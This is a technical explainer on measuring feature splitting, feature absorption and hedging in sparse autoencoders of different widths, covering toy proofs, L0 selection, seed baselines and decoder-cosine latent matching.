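# Measuring feature splitting and absorption across sparse autoencoder widths

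## What splitting and absorption are

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few simpler parts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders mainly to find out what language models represent internally. Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called the activation vector, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. Single entries in that list seldom have a clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more properties than it has neurons, so each property has a direction in activation space and the directions overlap slightly. Sparse autoencoders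 are meant to recover those directions.

The features a sparse autoencoder recovers depend on its size. Suppose a researcher trains one autoencoder with 512 units and another with 16,384 on the same activations. A unit that responds to a broad category in the first may have several narrower counterparts in the second, which is called feature splitting. The wider autoencoder may also have a unit for the broad category that doesn't respond to certain members of it, because more specific units respond to those members instead. This is called feature absorption, and it makes the broad unit look like a reliable detector of a property when it actually misses some cases.

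### Encoder, decoder, width and L0

A sparse autoencoder has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. Given an activation vector a, they compute

z = ReLU(E a + b)

â = D z + c

where E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, which is a single learned unit of the autoencoder. A latent fires on an input when its entry is above zero. Each latent also has one column of D, its decoder direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by the latent's activation and adds up the results. The output â, the reconstruction, is therefore a weighted sum of the directions of whichever latents fired.

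Training minimises the average over many inputs of

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, an L1 penalty that grows with the total activation of all latents. A larger λ means that fewer latents fire. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains that training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to match. Fixing the length of each decoder direction at one prevents this. Some newer designs, such as TopK autoencoders, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

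The full set of latents is called the dictionary, and the number of latents is the dictionary's width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. L0 is the mean number of latents that fire on one input, so a low L0 means high sparsity. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents with an L0 of 105, less than 1% of the latents fire on a typical token.

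Early papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, used "feature" both for a property that the network represents and for a unit of the autoencoder. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) uses "feature" only for the property, whether or not any autoencoder has learned it, and calls the unit a "latent". A latent may track a feature well, badly or not at all. Absorption is hard to describe without this distinction, because it consists of a latent failing to fire when its feature is present.

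### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues gave the first account of splitting. One of their examples is base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters and digits. Their 512-latent dictionary has one base64 latent, which seems to fire on every token of such strings. Their 4,096-latent dictionary has three, which together fire on roughly the same tokens, and their 16,384-latent dictionary has many more.

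Two of the three latents were easy to identify. One fires mostly on letters in base64 and the other mostly on digits. The digit latent gives less support to a digit as the next token. The researchers think this is because the tokenizer usually merges two adjacent digits into one token, so a lone digit is a sign that something else follows. The third latent had no obvious pattern until they decoded the strings that activated it most strongly and found that these encoded ordinary readable text, a distinction they had not been looking for.

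Latents can merge as well as split between one dictionary width and the next. In the smallest of the same dictionaries, one latent for technical prose fires on words such as "the" in mathematical writing and predicts generic nouns like "denominator" and "theorem". The dictionary with 16,384 latents has separate ones for machine learning, for abstract algebra and topology, and for gravitation and field theory, each with its own likely next words. Some of the finer latents draw on more than one coarse latent. Bricken and colleagues call the structure more complex than a tree.

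One conjecture is that the network has many specific features with similar directions, and that a narrow dictionary represents them with fewer, less specific latents. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives a simple formal model of splitting in a wider dictionary, where several children replace a latent with direction d and activation z. All the children have direction d, and each takes over the activation z on its own share of the inputs, with no overlap. Exactly one child then fires wherever the old latent fired, and just as strongly, so neither term of the loss changes. Splitting starts to lower the loss when the children's directions can differ a little, since each can then fit its own inputs more closely.

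Dorrell's analysis suggests that splitting has no natural stopping point until the dictionary is enormously wide. In the limit, an ideal dictionary has a separate latent for each ray of the data, meaning each set of inputs that differ only in strength. A split is therefore weak evidence about how the network organises a concept, and researchers disagree about whether to count it as a defect.

Chanin and colleagues give a plainer example, in which a latent for "starts with L" in a narrow dictionary might become two latents in a wider one, for uppercase and lowercase L. They found such a pair in Gemma Scope, a collection of dictionaries that Google DeepMind trained on its language model Gemma 2 2B. Both latents are in the same dictionary of about 16,000 latents, so the example shows the result of a split but not the change from a narrow dictionary to a wider one. The pair is easy to interpret,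 and the two latents can be used together to detect the letter L.

### Absorption

Absorption needs features that form a hierarchy. One feature is the parent of another if it is present every time the other, the child, is present. Every occurrence of the word "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S, so "starts with S" is the parent and "short" the child. A dictionary with two latents to spend on them can represent the pair in either of these ways:

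| Solution | Latent | Fires on | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | general | any word that starts with S | "starts with S" |
| Faithful | specific | "short" | "short" |
| Absorbed | general | words that start with S, except "short" | "starts with S" |
| Absorbed | specific | "short" | "short" plus "starts with S" |

Both solutions reconstruct every input correctly, but the faithful one fires two latents on "short" while the absorbed one fires only the specific latent. In the absorbed solution, the specific latent's decoder direction contains part of the general direction, and the general latent fails to fire on some inputs it should cover. Chanin and colleagues found an example in Gemma 2 2B, where a latent that otherwise tracks words beginning with S does not fire on "short".

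A person can state the boundary between an uppercase latent and a lowercase latent, but the exceptions of an absorbed latent look arbitrary because they depend on which latents the dictionary contains. The exceptions are also easy to overlook. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the inputs on which it fires most strongly, and that list leaves out the inputs where it fails to fire. Anyone can check a word's first letter, but for something like deception there may be no trustworthy labels to reveal the exceptions.

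"Absorption" has a second meaning in recent papers. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a parent and its children (fruit, with apple, banana and pear) collapsing into one shared direction, so that the dictionary loses the distinction between the children. In the sense used by Chanin and colleagues, the dictionary keeps the child, but the parent latent stops firing on the child's inputs.

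### Why a sparsity penalty favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues prove the point for a deliberately simple case. Let f₁ be the direction of the parent feature and f₂ that of the child, each of length one and at right angles to the other. Each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 (parent) | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
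| Latent 2 (child) | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

At δ = 0 this is the faithful solution, and at δ = 1 absorption is complete.

If only the parent is present, the input is f₁. Latent 1 has activation 1, latent 2 has activation 0, and the reconstruction is f₁. If both are present, the input is f₁ + f₂. The subtracted term in its encoder lowers latent 1 to 1 − δ, while latent 2 has activation 1. The decoder then produces

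(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

which is again exact. The part of the parent direction that latent 1 no longer supplies comes from latent 2. Reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ.

The sparsity cost does depend on δ. Let p₁₁ be the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability that the parent is present alone. Total activation is 2 − δ in the first case and 1 in the second, so the expected cost is

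p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

The sparsity penalty falls at a constant rate of p₁₁ as δ rises. If the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, with p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20, the penalty is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 without absorption and 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 = 0.25 with full absorption, a reduction of one sixth.

One detail of the proof departs from normal training. The child's decoder column f₂ + δf₁ grows longer as δ rises, which is the loophole that fixed lengths are there to close. Rescaling the column to length one forces latent 2 to fire more strongly, at √(1 + δ²), and the saving shrinks but does not vanish:

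| δ | Parent latent when both are present | Cost in the proof | Cost with unit-length columns | Mean number of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.25 |

The last column counts latents and ignores how strongly they fire. It only improves at full absorption, when the parent latent finally switches off.

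Absorption preserves reconstruction accuracy only because, in this hierarchy, the child never appears without the parent. If it did, latent 2 would still add δf₁, and the reconstruction would include part of the parent even though the parent was absent.

### Toy experiments and partial absorption

The proof compares solutions within one family but does not show whether training finds them. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder with four latents on artificial data made from four orthogonal features in a 50-dimensional space. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. When all four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly, with one latent per feature.

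The researchers then made one change, letting the second feature occur only with the first, still on 5% of inputs overall. This gives the same probabilities as in the worked example. The SAE now showed full absorption. The parent latent fired exactly when the parent was present without the child, and the child latent's decoder direction became a mixture of both features. The SAE learned the two unrelated features as cleanly as before. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, an earlier post about the same experiment, reports that on a sample input with both features, the parent latent has activation 0 and the child latent 1.42. This is very close to √2, the value that the algebra gives for full absorption with unit-length columns.

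Real features vary in strength, so a further run let the strength of the parent fluctuate around 1.0. (The paper gives the spread as a variance of 0.1, the post as a standard deviation of 0.1.) The outcome was less clear-cut:

| True parent | True child | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

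When both features are at full strength, the parent latent still fires, but at 0.22 instead of the true value of 1.0. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. The child latent adds the parent and child directions in a fixed ratio, so it cannot match a parent feature whose strength varies between inputs, and the parent latent makes up the difference. If the child latent's decoder direction has length one, its activation of 1.27 contributes about 0.78 of the parent direction, and the parent latent's 0.22 brings the total to 1.00. At a true parent strength of 0.90, the parent latent has only 0.12 left to add. At 0.75, the child latent's contribution slightly exceeds the true strength, and the parent latent turns off.

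Absorption also occurs when the hierarchy is not strict. When the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone otherwise, the parent latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both. In the post's version of this test, the parent latent fired at 0.61, and quadrupling the L1 coefficient stopped it from firing on the sample with both features. Removing the L1 penalty does not prevent absorption, since a TopK-style autoencoder trained on twelve features showed the same pattern. When only a fixed number of latents can fire, representing two features with one latent allows another latent to fire for something else.

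In all these cases, the parent latent changes in the encoder, while the child latent changes in the decoder. The post reports that forcing the encoder and decoder to use the same weights removed absorption in the toy setting, even with ten features represented in nine dimensions. A follow-up post, *Broken Latents*, found that sharing weights fails when there are fewer latents than true features. Autoencoders with shared weights trained on Gemma 2 2B still appeared to show absorption or something like it.

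*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the proof covers only one family of solutions, without offsets and with features of fixed strength, so it does not show that the best possible dictionary absorbs. Dorrell gives a more general argument, with no assumption about how the data arose, that no latent in an optimal dictionary turns on only while another is active. A faithful parent and child break this rule because the child turns on only while the parent is active, so an optimal dictionary has to represent them differently, by splitting or by absorption.

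But training may not reach the optimum. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with 256 features in 64 dimensions, most of them on data with some parent–child pairs. No latent met the criterion for a merged pair, a direction very close to a weighted sum of two features, but no run recovered the full set of features either. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet most latents pointed well away from any true feature, and 10 to 28 times too many of them fired. Plascencia lists several possible reasons, including the crowded data, with about eight features present at once, and the strict thresholds. The result is a reason to measure absorption in each dictionary instead of inferring it from the loss function. It is weaker evidence that absorption is rare, since Chanin and colleagues detected it in every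 language-model dictionary they tested.

### The two measurement questions

Splitting is a relation between dictionaries, so measuring it starts with identifying which latents in one dictionary correspond to which in another. Latents can be similar in the direction they write or in the inputs they fire on, and latents that are similar in one way can differ in the other. After an ideal split, each new latent has the old latent's direction but fires on only some of its inputs. After absorption, the general latent keeps its direction but stops firing on some inputs, while the specific latent fires on the same inputs but changes direction.

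Measuring absorption means measuring how often a latent fails to fire where its concept is present. This can't be done from the dictionary alone. It requires independent evidence that the concept is present, such as labels or a classifier trained on them, and a way to show that another latent has supplied the missing direction. Partial absorption also requires deciding what counts as failure, because a latent with an activation of 0.22 is still firing.

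## Choosing dictionaries that can be compared

Measuring the effect of width requires two dictionaries that differ in width and as little else as possible. Dictionaries from different projects rarely meet this condition, since they may also differ in layer, training text or design, each of which affects which latents appear. Even two runs of the same training setup produce partly different latents, so some of the difference between a narrow and a wide dictionary is unrelated to width.

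### Model, data and design

Both dictionaries should come from the same model, layer and site. The site is the point within the layer that supplies the activations, such as the output of its feedforward network (the MLP) or the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares dictionaries that differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights, by counting the latents they share. Dictionaries of MLP output agreed more than dictionaries of the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, two small language models, but not in Pythia, a third family of small models. Agreement was also lower in the early layers and the last one.

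ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty also agreed more across seeds than TopK dictionaries did, even at the same sparsity. Comparing a narrow ReLU dictionary with a wide TopK one would therefore mix the effect of architecture with the effect of width.

Dictionaries being compared should be trained on the same text, in the same order. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 5 million activations from a stream of text. Random choice left the average length of the activation vectors unchanged. A method that favours activations far from those already chosen raised it by 29% in Gemma 2 2B, and the resulting dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately. The benchmark suite SAEBench includes dictionaries trained identically at several widths, so a researcher may not need to train new ones.

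### Equal steps or equal compute

The compute needed for a training step grows roughly in proportion to width, because the encoder and decoder each have one vector per latent. A dictionary of 65,536 latents needs about four times as much compute per step as one of 16,384. Training both for the same number of steps with the same batch size uses the same number of tokens for each, whereas giving both the same total compute lets the narrow one train on about four times as many.

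Training every dictionary for the same number of steps is the better default for measuring the effect of width, because matching compute also changes the amount of training data. Matching compute is more suitable for finding which width gives the best dictionary for a fixed compute budget.

Even when both dictionaries train for the same number of steps, the average latent in the wider one has fewer firings to learn from. With an L0 of 64, the average latent fires on 0.39% of tokens in the narrower dictionary and 0.10% in the wider one. Over a billion tokens, that is 3.9 million firings against just under 1 million. Some apparent differences between the dictionaries may therefore disappear with more training. Researchers can check this by saving both dictionaries at several points during training and seeing whether the measured difference has settled.

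Training length can greatly affect how many latents are stable across seeds. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries of 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m with three seeds. Among the latents they could classify as either stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

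Absorption can also change with training. Ghosh and colleagues report that mean absorption in ReLU dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B, measured by SAEBench's score, was 9.8 percentage points higher after 500 million tokens than after 5 million. The difference was not statistically significant for BatchTopK dictionaries, which fix the average number of active latents over a batch. A researcher who trained dictionaries of one width on more tokens could mistake the effect of training for an effect of width.

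### Latents that never fire

Some latents, called dead latents, stop firing during training. Many training recipes add a loss term to revive them. Dead latents make a dictionary's nominal width misleading and distort any percentage calculated over all latents.

In the experiments of Lim and colleagues, 97.3% of latents were live at k = 64 (64 latents firing per token), but only 21.4%, or about 1,750 of 8,192, were live at k = 256. They counted a latent as live if it fired at least 100 times in 1.31 million test tokens, so the excluded latents include ones that fire rarely as well as dead ones. At k = 256, 3.4% of all latents were stable across seeds, compared with about 16% of live latents. Both percentages are correct, so a reader needs to know which one a paper reports.

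*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) filters latents without test text, keeping those whose encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine above 0.1. In the two-feature model of absorption from the previous section, a fully absorbed parent latent has an encoder–decoder cosine of about 0.71, so this filter would keep it.

A minimum firing count is riskier for a study of splitting because children fire less often than their parent. A minimum of 100 may remove many real children from the wide dictionary while removing almost nothing from the narrow one. It is safer to exclude only latents that never fire on a large sample, then repeat the measurement with a higher minimum. Dead latents should be left out of the matching. If two dictionaries started from the same weights, a latent that died early in both may still point in its starting direction and look like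 a perfect match.

### Why L0 is the hardest control

Researchers set L0 directly in TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries, but in ReLU dictionaries they control it only indirectly, through a penalty coefficient, and the same coefficient can give different L0 values. At a coefficient of 0.012, one of the ReLU configurations in Ghosh and colleagues' study had an L0 of 1,400 after 5 million tokens and 1,290 after 500 million. Because equal coefficients don't guarantee equal sparsity, researchers need to measure L0.

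Matching L0 is not enough to make dictionaries comparable either, because the L0 value itself affects what the latents represent. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) demonstrates this with artificial data whose features are known. Its smallest example has five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an input has two on average. One feature is positively correlated with the other four. A dictionary with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. A second dictionary, started at the correct solution and trained with an L0 of 1.8, moved away from it, and the latents for those four features each gained a component along the fifth feature's direction. When the correlation was made negative, this component was negative.

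A larger example had 50 features, with about 11 present at a time. An L0 of 11 gave the correct dictionary. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed several features, while many others remained correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected.

Low reconstruction error does not rule out latents that mix features. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary built from the true features. When too few latents may fire, a mixed latent can lower the error by reconstructing part of a feature that would otherwise be missing.

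A two-feature case shows the arithmetic. Suppose f₁ is present alone on 40% of inputs, f₁ and f₂ are present together on another 40%, and only one latent may fire. If one latent writes f₁ and the other f₂, the dictionary misses a whole feature whenever both are present, and the expected squared error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Now tilt the first latent towards f₂, in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4. The error is 0.308 when f₁ is alone and 0.077 when both are present, so the expected error falls to

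0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 ≈ 0.154

Here f₂ is a child of f₁. The fully absorbed solution from the previous section does even better, with no error and one latent firing each time. An L0 that is too low can therefore increase absorption directly.

### Using decoder cosines to choose L0

If many latents contain a little of the same feature, their decoder directions point slightly towards or away from one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with the mean pairwise decoder cosine. For a dictionary of n latents with decoder directions d₁ to dₙ, it is

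c = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

where the sum runs over every pair with i < j. The absolute value makes negative mixing count as much as positive mixing. If two otherwise unrelated latents of length one each have a component of 0.3 along a shared direction, their cosine is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of zero.

In the 50-feature example, c was lowest at the true L0. No true L0 is known for language models, so the researchers compared c with performance on more than 100 tasks by k-sparse probes, which are classifiers that may use only k latents. They trained BatchTopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, c rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and the probes performed best near that bend. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, but the curve for layer 5 of Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range above the bend.

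To use the measure, a researcher trains dictionaries of one width at several values of L0, perhaps 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400, and plots c against L0. A good L0 is just above the point where c starts to rise steeply as L0 decreases. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, and advise checking the choice with probes where labels exist. They found that most public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, but they estimate that a good L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250.

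Absorption also raises the measure c, because absorbing latents contain their parent's direction. A single L0 may be too high for some latents and too low for others. Within one width, c is a useful guide, but it is not suited to comparing widths, because adding latents changes which pairs enter the average.

The right L0 also depends on width. When the researchers trained a 25-latent dictionary on the 50-feature data, they expected it to represent the 25 most common features, about 7.6 of which are present at a time. As expected, c was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, not 11. If a 25-latent and a 50-latent dictionary have the same L0, the narrow one is too dense at 11 and the wide one is too sparse at 7.6.

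No single pairing of L0 values removes this problem, so a sound approach is to compare the two widths once at equal L0 and again with each at its own best L0. If the wider dictionary shows more splitting in both comparisons, L0 is unlikely to explain it. The L0 schedules used during training should also match. In the 50-feature example, dictionaries whose L0 started too high and came down to 11 recovered the correct features, but those whose L0 started too low kept many wrong ones.

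### Feature hedging in the narrow dictionary

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that narrow dictionaries have their own distortion, so a comparison with a wide dictionary can't assume that the narrow one represents the general features accurately. When a dictionary has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, one latent may track the first feature and include part of the second.

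Their simplest experiment uses one latent and two features. The parent is present on 25% of inputs, and the child on 20% of those. The latent learned mostly the parent's direction, plus a component about a quarter as large in the child's direction. This component appeared in both the encoder and the decoder. A stronger L1 penalty did not remove it, because the child never appears without the parent, so including the child's direction does not make the latent fire more often.

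| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | pressure for sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Latents available | one for each feature | too few for both features |
| Child's direction in the parent's encoder | negative | positive |
| Child's direction in the parent's decoder | absent | positive |
| Features must be | parent and child | correlated |
| Worse in dictionaries that are | wider | narrower |

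Hedging can make a general latent appear to change between widths even when it still represents the same feature. If the narrow latent's decoder includes one child feature at a quarter strength, its cosine with the pure parent direction is 0.97. With sixteen such children, all orthogonal to one another, the cosine would be 0.71. If the wide dictionary has a separate latent for each child and its general latent's decoder is the pure parent direction, the two general latents would only just pass the 0.7 threshold that many studies use for a match.

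To measure hedging in real dictionaries, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. They also continued training the original on the same tokens, so that the extra training could not explain the difference. Let δᵢ be the difference between the two versions of old latent i's decoder direction. The hedging degree is the average over all L old latents of how much of δᵢ lies in the span of the new latents, minus the same quantity for random ones:

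h = (1/L) Σ ( ‖Proj(δᵢ, new)‖ − ‖Proj(δᵢ, random)‖ )

The decoder was used because, in toy models, absorption leaves the parent feature's decoder direction unchanged. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below than at larger widths. It fell as width increased but was still above zero at 65,536.

In a further test, Chanin and colleagues added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent fired on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that appears in these and other links. Someone comparing the dictionaries before and after would see a general latent become purer and a specific one appear. This closely resembles splitting, except that the old latent remains instead of being replaced by a group of children.

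### The seed baseline

Even with every setting matched, two dictionaries will differ because training started from different random weights. To measure how much, the researcher computes a seed baseline by repeating the measurement used across widths on two dictionaries of equal width that differ only in their seed.

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries from different random seeds on the same text in the same order. They matched the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on an MLP of Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents, and dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other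 eight dictionaries.

The shared fraction fell as width or k increased and rose with longer training. Because it falls with width, a baseline from the narrow dictionary alone will usually overestimate the shared fraction for the wide one, so researchers comparing widths need a baseline at each width.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure. Across 96 TopK dictionaries trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, the average latent had a close match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. The model, site, width and matching criterion all differ from those in the Pythia experiment. A match required only a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with the nearest latent. The baseline and the cross-width measurement must therefore use the same matching criterion.

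Their averages also combine two distinct groups of latents. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and removing the unstable ones did little harm to reconstruction. This makes splitting particularly difficult to study, because the more specific latents that a wider dictionary adds also tend to fire rarely.

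In Lim and colleagues' results, the share of stable latents fell from 64.2% at k = 64 to 55.7% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256. This doesn't mean that a lower L0 is always better. In Pythia-70m, k = 256 is half of the 512 activation dimensions, whereas an L0 of 200 in Gemma 2 2B is less than a tenth of its 2,304. Lim and colleagues also note that a shared data order probably makes seeds easier to match, so changing the order as well may lower agreement further.

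A valid seed baseline needs dictionaries trained from different starting weights. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of the earlier archetypal autoencoder to shared starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope used the same seed, so the collection can't supply a seed baseline without further training.

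### How much training data a match needs

Ghosh and colleagues measured how closely dictionaries trained on small amounts of data match one trained on 500 million tokens. They used the same strict criterion as Paulo and Belrose:

| Model and design | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
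| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

Reconstruction levelled off much earlier. On a measure of how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions, one BatchTopK dictionary of Qwen3-8B scored 0.984 after 5 million tokens and 0.989 after 500 million. Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that a dictionary has trained long enough for its individual latents to be compared.

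The table does not isolate the effect of data. The paper says the number of training steps is fixed, but also that training uses each activation only once. At the stated batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000, so longer training may explain part of the gain. The runs may also have shared their starting weights, because two of the paper's three example matched pairs have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. The 47% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well two 500-million-token dictionaries with different seeds would match.

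### Subtracting the baseline

Suppose a dictionary of 32,768 latents shares 35% of them with a wider dictionary, leaving 65% without a partner. If two narrow dictionaries with different seeds share only 42%, as in the Pythia experiment, then 58% would lack a partner even without a change of width. The unmatched share is 7 percentage points higher in the comparison across widths.

Subtraction gives only a net figure. Invented counts for 10,000 of the narrow latents show what it can hide:

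| | Shared with the wide dictionary | Not shared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the second seed | 3,200 | 1,000 | 4,200 |
| Not shared with the second seed | 300 | 5,500 | 5,800 |
| Total | 3,500 | 6,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 4,200 latents that recurred in the second seed, 1,000 (24%) were missing from the wide dictionary. Another 300 recurred in the wide dictionary but not in the second seed, so the net change is 700. The 1,000 are the best candidates for splitting, but the 24% needs a baseline, because some latents that recur in a second seed will be missing from a third. If a third narrow dictionary lacks 15% of the same 4,200 latents, only about 9 of the 24 percentage points can be attributed to width.

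For each pair of dictionaries, a researcher should record:

- the model, layer, site and architecture;
- the training text and its order, the number of tokens and steps, and the batch size;
- each width, with the number of live latents and the test used to count them;
- the L0 of each dictionary as measured on the same text, and its mean pairwise decoder cosine beside those of other L0 values at that width;
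- the seeds, and whether the starting weights differed;
- the seed baseline at both widths, under the same matching rule and threshold as the cross-width comparison.

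## Matching latents by decoder direction

The most direct way to find corresponding latents in two dictionaries is to compare their decoder directions. Dictionaries trained at the same site write into the same activation space, so a researcher can compare any latent in one with any latent in the other without running the language model. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which compares dictionaries for an image model across seeds, found that matching by decoder direction and matching by activations ranked the methods in the same order. It uses decoder matching by default because this doesn't require running the model.

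Encoder directions are less suitable for matching latents. In their post introducing SAE stitching, Bussmann and Leask point out that training shapes the encoder partly to avoid interference from other latents, while the decoder direction determines what a latent adds to the reconstruction. Absorption, for example, alters the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder direction.

### Nearest matches in both directions

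Let the narrow dictionary have decoder directions n₁, n₂ and so on, and the wide one w₁, w₂ and so on. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide every decoder column by its length.
2. Compute the cosine of every wide direction with every narrow one. With columns of length one, this is a single matrix multiplication.
3. For each wide latent i, record the highest cosine in the narrow dictionary, s(i) = maxⱼ (wᵢ · nⱼ), and the narrow latent that gives it.
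4. For each narrow latent j, record the highest cosine in the wide dictionary, t(j) = maxᵢ (wᵢ · nⱼ), and the wide latent that gives it.

Both s and t are maximum cosine similarities. The cosines should keep their signs, because activations are never negative, so two latents with opposite directions have opposite effects. For widths of 16,384 and 65,536, the matrix of cosines has about 1.07 billion entries, or 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes each, but a program can compute it in blocks and keep only the maxima.

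An invented example with two narrow latents and four wide ones shows how s and t differ:

| | Wide 1 | Wide 2 | Wide 3 | Wide 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow A | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Narrow B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

When each wide latent is matched to its nearest narrow latent, latents 1, 2 and 3 all match A, and latent 4 has no close match. In the other direction, A matches wide latent 1 and B matches wide latent 3.

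The values of s show which wide latents have a similar direction in the narrow dictionary. A low value suggests that the wide dictionary has learned something the narrow one lacks. The wide latents matched to the same narrow latent also form a first list of its possible children, in this case three for A.

The value of t shows whether a narrow latent still has a close counterpart in the wider autoencoder. A low value suggests that the latent's direction has disappeared or broken up into several quite different ones. But t records only the best match, so A would get 0.85 whether it had one child or fifty.

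The means also differ, at 0.675 for s and 0.785 for t here, so a published "mean maximum cosine similarity" between dictionaries of different widths is ambiguous unless the paper states the direction of matching.

### One-to-one matching

A one-to-one matching puts each latent in at most one pair and maximizes the total cosine across pairs. The Hungarian algorithm finds this matching exactly. In the example, it pairs A with wide latent 1 and B with wide latent 3, for a total cosine of 1.57. Wide latent 3 is paired with B even though it is closer to A. Wide latent 2 has no partner despite its cosine of 0.80 with A, so it looks as new as wide latent 4.

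Restricting matches to one-to-one makes sense for dictionaries of equal width. If ten latents in one dictionary all resemble the same latent in the other, nearest matching counts ten matches, while one-to-one matching pairs only one of them with that latent and has to match the other nine elsewhere. The choice may matter little at equal width, though. Paulo and Belrose tried both methods on their Pythia dictionaries and found that most latents had the same cosine either way, and that the share passing their 0.7 test was essentially unchanged.

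The standard version of one-to-one matching for sets of unequal size matches every vector in the smaller set exactly once and every vector in the larger set at most once. *On the Relation Between Autoencoders and Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) uses it to compare sets of mutation patterns. The number of pairs can't exceed the narrow width, so matching 16,384 latents to 65,536 leaves at least 49,152 wide latents (75%) unmatched, whatever their directions. If every narrow latent had split neatly into four children, this method would pair each narrow latent with one child and leave the other three unmatched.

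One-to-one matching is therefore good for comparing seeds, but nearest matching is better for finding children and for the accompanying seed baseline.

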